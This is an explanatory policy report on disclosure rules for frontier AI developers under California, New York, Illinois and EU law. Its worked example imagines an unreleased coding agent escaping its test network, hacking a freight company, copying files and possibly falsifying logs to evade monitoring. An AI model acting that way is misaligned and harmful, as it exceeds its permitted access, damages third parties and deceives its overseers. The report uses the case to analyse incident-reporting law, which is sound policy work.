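# Model-neutral versus firm-specific rules for disclosure by frontier AI developers

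## What is the difference between a model-neutral and a firm-specific disclosure rule?

Disclosure rules for frontier AI require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public, or a government, how they test those models, what risks they find and what goes wrong. Most of these rules are recent. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. The European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act. Governments can also send a letter, subpoena or order to a single company, which is an older and blunter method.

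Suppose an AI model at one company breaks out of its test environment. To learn more, a government can question the company. This is quick, and the government can go straight to the relevant logs and emails, but it won't learn whether the company's competitors have the same fault. Alternatively, it can write a rule requiring every comparable company to report such events. This takes longer, and the drafters have to decide in advance what to ask for.

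A government can use both approaches, and members of the US Congress were preparing to in late 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas were coming, and Democrats signalled that they would examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Meanwhile, Representative Lori Trahan was revising a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting.

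### The two kinds of rule

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A statute needs a more precise definition because, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, the meaning of "frontier model" is not self-evident, and nobody can comply with or enforce a rule without some way to tell which products it covers. Each law therefore sets its own threshold, usually in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) used to train a model. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the AI Act has one at 10^25.

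A model-neutral rule uses general criteria to define which developers and models it covers and what it requires, and it applies equally to all that meet those criteria. A firm-specific measure is a law, order, demand or agreement that binds a named company, or that a government applies to one company but not to others in the same position.

"Model-neutral" has no settled usage in law or policy writing, so it may mean something different elsewhere. It is also distinct from "technological neutrality", which Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, use for the capacity of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to cover kinds of service that did not exist when legislators drafted it. The two terms differ because a law can have that capacity and still treat two identical companies differently.

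### From a general duty to a statute with a name in it

Between the two poles lies a range, and most real measures fall somewhere inside it.

The most general disclosure rule applies to all developers of a certain kind of product. Article 53 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation ready for the regulator, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It sets no minimum size. California has a similarly broad duty. The digest to the California Legislature's *SB 53* describes an existing law that requires developers of generative AI systems open to Californians to post documentation about their training data. A single company can still challenge a duty this broad in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has asked the federal courts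 to block a California law on training-data disclosure, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges appeared sceptical of the challenge in November.

A duty that applies above a measured threshold exempts developers below it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of who trained it. The model is then classified as having systemic risk, and its provider takes on further duties.

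Designation is a regulator's decision that a named company meets general criteria and therefore takes on extra duties. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, named three services that had each declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission had little discretion over the user threshold but more over the category, because it had to decide whether a chatbot was a search engine. It decided that ChatGPT was one, calling it a hybrid service that can search the web. The AI Act has a looser form of designation, which applies to a model and imposes duties on its provider. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has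 new reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Individual judgement can also favour a provider, which may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the Act's threshold.

A demand or order to one firm is even more specific, because only that firm has to answer. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider's documentation, plus any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. Although the power covers every provider, each request is a firm-specific measure. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is also firm-specific.

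A negotiated agreement binds, at most, the companies that sign it. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, counts it among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the administration has favoured. Several leading developers had earlier made promises to the US government that dealt more directly with disclosure. They committed to report their systems' capabilities and limitations, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues recount in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024).

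The most firm-specific kind of rule is a statute that names a firm. The usual American example is the 2024 law on apps controlled by foreign adversaries, which names ByteDance and TikTok, though it concerns ownership rather than disclosure and falls outside frontier AI. SB 53 does not name any company.

### Whom a rule covers, and what each company owes

People who argue about "one rule for everyone" often confuse the question of which companies a rule covers with the question of whether all of those companies owe the same disclosures. A rule can cover many companies, require more disclosure from some than from others, and still be model-neutral, provided that general criteria determine what each company owes.

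Article 53 covers providers of any size that offer general-purpose models. It exempts them from the documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless the model carries systemic risk. Two companies may therefore have different documentation duties under the same article, depending on how they release their models and how capable those models are. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, divides its duties by revenue. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, all frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and notify the state of critical incidents, while only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework.

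Conversely, a measure can impose the same duties on every company it covers and still be firm-specific. For example, a government could send an identical questionnaire to three companies of its choosing but not to a fourth that resembles them.

### A test by substitution

In most cases, a disclosure rule is model-neutral if a different developer that had trained the same model with the same computing power, earned the same revenue and suffered the same incident would owe the same disclosure. If that developer would not, the duty attaches to the company rather than to the facts, and the rule is firm-specific.

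Thresholds easily pass as model-neutral. Designation does too if the regulator is consistent, which the Commission has at least promised to be. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible executive vice-president, as saying that the Commission "will not hesitate to designate any platform that meets the threshold". If another service with 50 million users went undesignated for years while ChatGPT carried the extra duties, the rule would be firm-specific in practice, even though its criteria are general.

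Demands to a single firm are harder to classify because under Article 91 the Commission "may" request information, which leaves it free not to. The text therefore doesn't establish whether the Commission would make the same demand of a comparable company. The evidence would have to come from how it has treated such companies, but there may be none, because there are few frontier developers and even fewer public incidents. A demand that the Commission would make of any comparable company is still firm-specific, since only the recipient must answer, but it is based on what the company did rather than who it is.

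The test also depends on describing a company's "factual position" honestly. Having had a serious incident is part of that position, and so is having a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A headquarters address is also part of it, in a sense, but a rule based on a specific address would effectively name the company. A threshold that only one company happens to meet also passes the test, so there is reason to ask why the drafters chose it.

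### Model-neutral is not model-based

The word "model" is used differently in "model-neutral" and "model-based." Whether model-based regulation applies depends on a property of the model, such as the computing power used to train it. Whether entity-based regulation applies depends on a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) disagrees with supporters of compute thresholds about what to measure, and argues that the company is the better target.

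A rule is model-neutral if its measurement applies to every developer. The 10^25 threshold in the AI Act is model-based and model-neutral. A duty on every company that spends more than a stated sum on AI research would be entity-based and also model-neutral. An order about one named model from one named developer is model-based but firm-specific. So far, Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against compute thresholds provides no reason to prefer single-firm demands.

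### Four forms of disclosure

Academic proposals for reporting to governments came before most of the laws. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed three building blocks for regulation: setting safety standards, requiring registration and reporting, and making developers comply with the standards. A year later, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report their plans for current and upcoming training runs only to governments. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own. Both proposals addressed frontier developers as a class. Before the second paper appeared, President Biden's 2023 executive order had created a reporting duty for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January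 2025.

The laws and proposals since then mostly use four forms of disclosure.

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. It is most useful to outside researchers and regulators, who can later compare the company's conduct with the procedure it committed to in advance. Companies wrote such documents before any law required them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a safety framework in December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the frameworks METR had studied for its original 2024 report used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for instance in helping to make biological weapons, at which the company promises stronger precautions.

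A model report, which developers often call a system card, comes out with a particular model and describes its capabilities, limits and test results. Its readers are customers deciding whether to use the model, businesses that build products on it, and researchers who want to check the developer's claims. The framework, by contrast, sets out what the company will do in general.

An incident report notifies a regulator, within a fixed time, that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm or has escaped control. New York allows 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. The AI Act's deadline is vaguer, requiring providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports are meant to warn officials early, so that they can respond and spot a fault that several companies share. Companies may fear that a report will be treated as a confession, but act legal's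 *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, in the European Commission's view, filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

A confidential filing goes only to a regulator. It suits information that would help competitors or attackers if it were public, and it can cover models that a company uses internally but has not released, for which customers have no report to read. New York will require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers report confidentially to the federal government on how far they have automated their own AI research, each quarter and whenever something material changes. Outsiders cannot check a confidential filing, so its value depends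 on whether the agency that receives it has staff who can understand it and the authority to act on it.

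## What would a rule that treats all frontier developers alike require them to disclose?

Legislators have already written most of such a rule. Illinois's SB 315 imposes six disclosure duties: a safety framework, a report with each model, summaries of the risk from a developer's internal use of its models, incident reports, protection for employees who raise concerns, and a check by outsiders. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act each impose some of these duties, but not all.

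California was the first state to act. Its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and signed amendments negotiated with lawmakers in March 2026 (legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the original text. Illinois followed in July 2026.

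In the EU, the AI Act states the duties briefly, and a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts gives the details. Companies may sign the Code or show that they comply with the Act in another way. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter and Meta has not. A company that doesn't sign can expect more requests for information, because the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, will know less about how the company works.

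Lawyers disagree about how consistent the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois law as an addition to an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions have support in the statutes, which share long passages almost word for word, including those on the topics of the framework, the contents of the model report and the definition of a reportable incident. They differ on deadlines, on which agency receives the filings and on whether anyone outside the company has to check them.

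All three state acts use California's computing threshold and New York's $500 million revenue line, above which a developer counts as "large" and has heavier duties. They also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The acts do not require disclosure about bias, privacy or everyday errors. The EU Code's list of risks is similar but adds harmful manipulation.

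| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it and review it yearly | As California, but "in detail" | As California | Signatories give it to the AI Office |
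| Model report | All developers publish basic facts at release; large ones add risk summaries | As California | As California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Signatories give it to the AI Office before release |
| Risk from internal use | Large developers send a summary every three months to the Office of Emergency Services | Same schedule, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Same schedule, to the state emergency management agency | No separate filing |
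| Incident report | All developers, within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | All developers, within 72 hours, to the same office as above | All developers, within 72 hours, to the agency and the Attorney General | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, to the AI Office |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | As California | As California | No separate deadline |
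| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; large developers run an anonymous channel | No section | As California | No retaliation; yearly notice to staff |
| Outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of large developers' compliance | Independent tests of new models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

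### What the public gets to read

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters. These include the capability levels at which it thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions it takes when a model reaches those levels, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The last is risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

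Each developer chooses the capability levels and precautions in its own framework, and under the state laws a large developer that fails to comply with its framework commits a violation. This gives a company a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is hard to break. But a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see it weaken a promise. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. None of the three acts, however, sets a minimum level of caution.

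California's framework "describes how" a developer approaches each topic, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the developer handles it. Kodama and Chen conclude that New York requires a more detailed document, but New York's Act does not define "in detail", so for now a company has to guess how much more to write.

The second public document is a report that every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A reader learns almost nothing about danger from these items. Only large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps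 they took under the framework. A company can comply by putting all this in its usual system card.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic model report and report critical incidents, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An analysis in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* instead described these as duties of "large" developers. That description is more accurate for enforcement, because SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers, as do the matching penalties in New York and Illinois. A small company that trains a frontier model and conceals an incident would therefore break the law without facing that penalty.

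The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework requirement until 2028 but not the model report requirement, which takes effect with the rest of the Act in January 2027. From then, a large developer must summarise assessments conducted under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap should matter little, because the same companies already need a framework in California.

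The EU Code relies less on the public. Its signatories send the framework and the model report to the AI Office, and they publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office therefore sees more than the public does in California, though outside researchers may see less than they would under California's rules.

### What goes only to officials

Under the state acts, "deploy" means to make a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.

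The word "any" weakens the duty, because a company that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The framework limits this loophole somewhat, because the company must describe in it how it assesses that risk and then do what it described. A developer in California can also set a different schedule, if it is reasonable and the developer informs the state in writing, but in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to the change.

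New York and Illinois also require large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement. It names the company, its offices, three contacts and its main owners (anyone with 5% or more, if the company is privately held). Developers must renew their registration every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Both states charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme and can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file. Registration gives officials a list of companies and contacts, but little information about safety.

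For incident reports, all three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

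Most near misses fall outside this list. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's best model and nobody was injured, the theft alone would not count in any of the three states. The EU Code treats weight theft as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives the developer five days to report it.

The reports also differ in depth. A state report needs little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend it later but has no duty to follow up. A report under the EU Code, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, covers the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective measures. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.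 They must also monitor press coverage, research papers and incident databases for signs of problems they have not noticed.

A short form suits an early warning, when the developer knows little. But an official checking whether two companies have the same fault needs to know the root cause, which only the EU Code requires developers to disclose.

### Employees and auditors

Employees are one safeguard against omissions by a developer that controls every document. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against staff who work on the risk of critical incidents for reporting a reasonable belief that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" through catastrophic risk or has broken the Act. These staff may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly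 updates to anyone who uses it, and show the disclosures to directors every quarter, except to a director whom the disclosure accuses.

California's law also requires a company sued for retaliation to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway, once the employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there must rely on general employment law. In the EU, the Code forbids retaliation against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks. Kodama and Chen add that employees under EU-law contracts have had enforceable protection since August 2026.

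Illinois is the first state to require an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

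Under these laws, the auditor mostly checks whether the company followed a framework that it wrote. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer with a weak framework had followed it perfectly. Under the EU Code, by contrast, independent evaluators test the model itself. They should get enough access, computing power and time to do so. The recommended time is at least 20 business days before release. A developer can skip this step if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A general rule could require both evaluators to test what the model can do and auditors to check whether the company did what it promised.

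### What a company may withhold, and what a breach costs

All three states let a developer redact its published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The developer first decides what qualifies. The state acts expressly give the unredacted text to only one outsider, the Illinois auditor.

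Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. Officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government, but the public gets only anonymised totals in an annual report. California's annual reports start in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, the agencies may struggle to give specifics without identifying a developer.

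Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.005% of its revenue. The EU maximum for the same company would be $600 million. The state caps apply per violation, so fines for several failures could add up. Still, bad publicity probably matters more to such a company than the fine.

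### One incident under four laws

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased coding agent. The agent runs on a model above the 10^26 threshold, and its task is to repair software inside a closed network. On Monday 1 March 2027, it reaches the internet through a badly configured server, guesses a password, enters a freight company's systems and copies some customer files. The developer's engineers notice at 10 a.m. on Wednesday and shut the agent down. Nobody is injured, and the freight company spends $200,000 on repairs.

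Most people would call this a serious safety incident. Under the three state acts, the developer probably doesn't have to report it.

The agent took another company's files rather than model weights, so the provision on weights does not apply. The developer arguably lost control of the agent, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A lawyer who thought the incident was reportable would have to rely on one of the other two definitions.

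The first possibility is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The natural reading is that such a risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, and $200,000 is one five-thousandth of the $1 billion in the definition. But the provision on harm contains no figure, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks, so a cautious lawyer could read the provision as covering smaller harm from the same kind of event.

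The stronger argument concerns deception, and it depends on facts that only the developer has. If the agent only used an open route, it deceived nobody. If it falsified its logs so that the monitoring system missed it, it may have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer. The acts exclude behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. A coding exercise is not such a test, but a test of whether agents try to escape would be, and a hacking exercise falls somewhere between the two. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the acts do not define. The developer judges all this first, and if it decides that the incident does not qualify, the state may never learn of it.

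If the logs do show deception, the deadlines differ. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred. If the engineers knew that much at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, both reports are due by 10 a.m. on Saturday 6 March. California allows 15 days from discovery, so its report is due by 18 March. New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Whether it covers an agent tested in California might depend on whether breaking into a server in New York counts as "operating" there.

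The EU Code is more likely to require a report. It gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the report would be due by Monday 8 March. The breach need not cause death or injury, or harm approaching $1 billion. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) will not settle those criteria, because it concerns a separate duty for high-risk AI systems.

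The EU duty also may not cover the agent. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. The developer could therefore argue that the duty does not apply to an unreleased model. If the agent is a version of a model already on sale, the AI Office could reply that the duty does apply.

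If the agent had instead entered a hospital's systems and disabled equipment that kept patients alive, the danger of death would be imminent. The states' 24-hour deadline would then apply, but only if the event first qualified as a critical safety incident. That would still require deception, an injury or a broad reading of the harm provision. In the EU, serious disruption to critical infrastructure would shorten the deadline to two days.

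State officials might hear about the freight company in other ways. If the developer assessed the catastrophic risk afterwards and treated the test as internal use, it would have to submit a summary within about three months. An employee in California or Illinois could tell the Attorney General. Members of the public can also file incident reports, which the agencies may review but do not have to. None of the state acts requires the developer to tell the freight company, though data breach laws might.

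The example shows a drawback of copying a definition across three states. A developer needs to analyse an incident only once, but an event that falls outside the definition in one state falls outside it in all three. California's annual review may not help, because it covers only the definitions that determine which models and developers fall under the Act. New York is better placed, since its office can adopt rules that add reporting requirements.

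### What a common format would add

The California Legislature wrote in its findings for SB 53 that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The Act standardises the list of topics but not what companies write under each. Two developers can both comply while using different capability levels, tests and units, so a reader comparing their reports will struggle to tell which model is more dangerous. A common format would address this problem.

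Common definitions are the furthest along, because the state acts already share theirs. Smaller terms still lack an agreed meaning, such as what counts as internal use or when deception shows materially increased risk. A regulator could settle many of these with worked examples like the one about the freight company, so that developers would know in advance whether an event meets a definition.

Fixed test conditions would make results comparable. Suppose developer A gives its model one attempt at each hacking task and reports a 30% success rate, while developer B gives its model ten attempts, counts any success, and reports 60%. If the attempts are independent and all the tasks are equally hard, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance in a single attempt. A's model would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time, and B's 60%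 corresponds to less than 9% per attempt, so A's model is better at hacking despite its lower reported score. Real attempts are seldom independent, but the ranking can still change with the test conditions. A standard report would therefore state the number of attempts, the tools and computing power available, and whether the safeguards were switched on.

The EU Code goes some way towards this by setting out the access and resources that evaluators should have, but it does not make every company run the same test. A fixed test goes out of date quickly, and companies can train their models to do well on it, so a sensible rule would standardize how developers report their test conditions and let the regulator replace the tests.

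Machine-readable filings would let a researcher load every developer's results into one table instead of copying them out of long documents. Illinois requires this format for the risk summaries in model reports, "to facilitate verification of model claims". But the Act doesn't specify a file type or a set of fields. If each company invents its own, software will be able to read the files but not compare them.

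Developers could eventually satisfy several governments with one filing. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, though New York would still receive a copy of each report. Illinois has a similar provision but accepts only a federal regime that also requires independent audits. No company can use these provisions yet because no federal rule qualifies, and Congress is still debating one.

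### Reporting on automated research

A common format helps only with subjects that a rule covers, and the existing laws barely cover how much of a developer's research its own AI systems carry out. This matters because a company that automates its research might improve its models much faster than outsiders expect, and might understand less about how they were developed. The confidential federal reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would cover it.

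The states' summaries of internal use are also quarterly and confidential, but they depend on the developer having assessed a catastrophic risk. A company that had AI agents run most of its experiments, and saw no catastrophic risk in that, could leave this out of its summary. The proposal would require the company to report the degree of automation whether or not it thought the automation was dangerous, so officials could see a trend before anyone had to agree on what it meant.

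The main difficulty is measurement. One developer might count the share of its code that AI systems write, another the hours they save, and a third the projects they complete without help. Each figure could be accurate, but a company could report a very high share of AI-written code while its researchers still chose every experiment. Without a common measure, the government could follow each company's progress over time but could not compare companies. The proposal's requirement to report material changes has a similar weakness, because the developer will decide what counts as material unless the rule says otherwise.

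## Which companies would a general rule cover, and can its threshold single some out?

A coverage threshold determines which developers a rule applies to. Legislators can base it on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, its spending on research, or what the model can do. California, New York and Illinois combine computing power with revenue. None of these measures exactly identifies the companies whose models are dangerous. Because there are few frontier developers, a small change to the threshold can determine whether one particular company has to disclose anything.

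### Training compute

A developer can calculate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity used and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. The developer can calculate this before the run starts, which LawAI counts as an advantage because the company learns early whether a law will apply to it.

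LawAI also describes compute as easy to verify, but so far that is true only for the developer, which has the logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures developers report themselves and have no independent technical way to check them.

The total also depends on whether the developer counts crashed training runs, failed experiments, and the use of one model to generate training data for another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting everything the developer spent on the project, including versions it abandoned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would leave out abandoned versions, which Casper and colleagues think would let developers omit much of their work. But Casper and colleagues would exempt work done purely to reduce risks to society,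 such as removing child abuse material from training data, so that no company skips it to stay under the threshold. Under their proposal, developers would file an itemised account that an auditor could check.

SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (extra training for a narrower purpose), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A model that used 9×10^25 operations in its main run and another 2×10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore totals 1.1×10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold.

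The rule is less clear when a different company did the main training run. Curl (2025) thinks the statute probably adds that company's compute to the total (*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*). If so, Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen (one whose weights anyone can download), might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. Alibaba had not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor the state could have worked out the total. But the Act's definition of a frontier developer, in the text that AGORA reproduces, refers to computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that Airbnb would count only its own. That reading would exempt not only Airbnb but also a company that turns someone else's open-weight model into a product close to the frontier.

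SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to LawAI, it would have covered a company that used at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. Casper and colleagues would generally not count the compute used to create free, open resources, since anyone can obtain them. They suggest an exception for resources that the same developer released recently, say within six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it and restart the count.

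Distillation, training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", creates a similar gap. If the teacher took 2×10^26 operations and the student 3×10^25, the student is well below California's threshold unless the teacher's operations also count, which would put it well above. SB 53 does not mention teacher models. A company that trained both would already be a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it arguably wouldn't have to produce a model report for the student, or an incident report if only the student caused harm. If a competitor trained the teacher, the Act might not cover the student's developer at all.

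Curl suggests that California may need to add the teacher's compute, and Casper and colleagues would count it too. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model reported to have cost under $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which they say DeepSeek distilled V3. A teacher's compute is harder to count when another company owns the model and keeps the figure secret, so they would accept reasonable estimates.

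Even an accurate count becomes less useful over time. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's 10^26 line. It had learned to reason at length before answering, and such models improve when they have more computing power during use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that this "test-time compute" and reinforcement learning have become more important relative to pre-training, the initial training run that early thresholds were meant to measure.

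SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that no existing threshold counts compute used to run a model. A developer could therefore train a model to just below the threshold and then use a lot of compute to run it. The paper also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list other ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an existing model.

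A fixed compute threshold can also come to cover too many companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, a frontier developer would use 64 times as much after three years, and a threshold originally set at the frontier would be far below it. Computing also gets cheaper, so more ordinary companies could afford to cross the threshold. To prevent this, SB 1047's drafters limited coverage to models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

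### Revenue and research spending

Financial thresholds are easier for officials to check because companies already keep accounts for auditors and tax authorities. SB 53's $500 million threshold applies to the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are people or companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A company that first passes $500 million in 2026 therefore becomes a large developer only in 2027.

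The main weakness of a revenue test is that a laboratory can fund itself with investors' money and train very capable models before it sells anything. A developer could also stay under the threshold by letting a partner that is not an affiliate sell access to its model and collect the income.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) uses "AI-derived revenue" instead and adjusts the threshold for inflation. Counting only AI revenue avoids treating a supermarket chain with a small AI team as a major AI company. But someone must then decide, for instance, how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from its AI-written answers.

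A spending test covers a laboratory that has no product. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. Including plans would bring in a well-funded newcomer before it had spent the money. However, the same chips can train models and serve customers, so a company near the threshold could book some research as an operating cost. The threshold also becomes outdated, because a developer that finds a cheaper method may never reach it.

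Casper and colleagues recommend separate compute and cost thresholds, either of which would trigger the law. A developer can often use less compute by spending more money, or spend less by using more compute. For example, generating data by machine takes a great deal of compute but costs much less than paying people to write it, which takes none. A company that designs its project to avoid one threshold is therefore more likely to meet the other.

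### Measured capability

A capability test comes closest to what legislators care about. An early version of SB 1047 would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The European Commission can take benchmark results into account when it designates a model. In the US, a June 2026 order by President Trump created a scheme for "covered frontier models" that relies on a classified capability test, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter June 2026* (2026).

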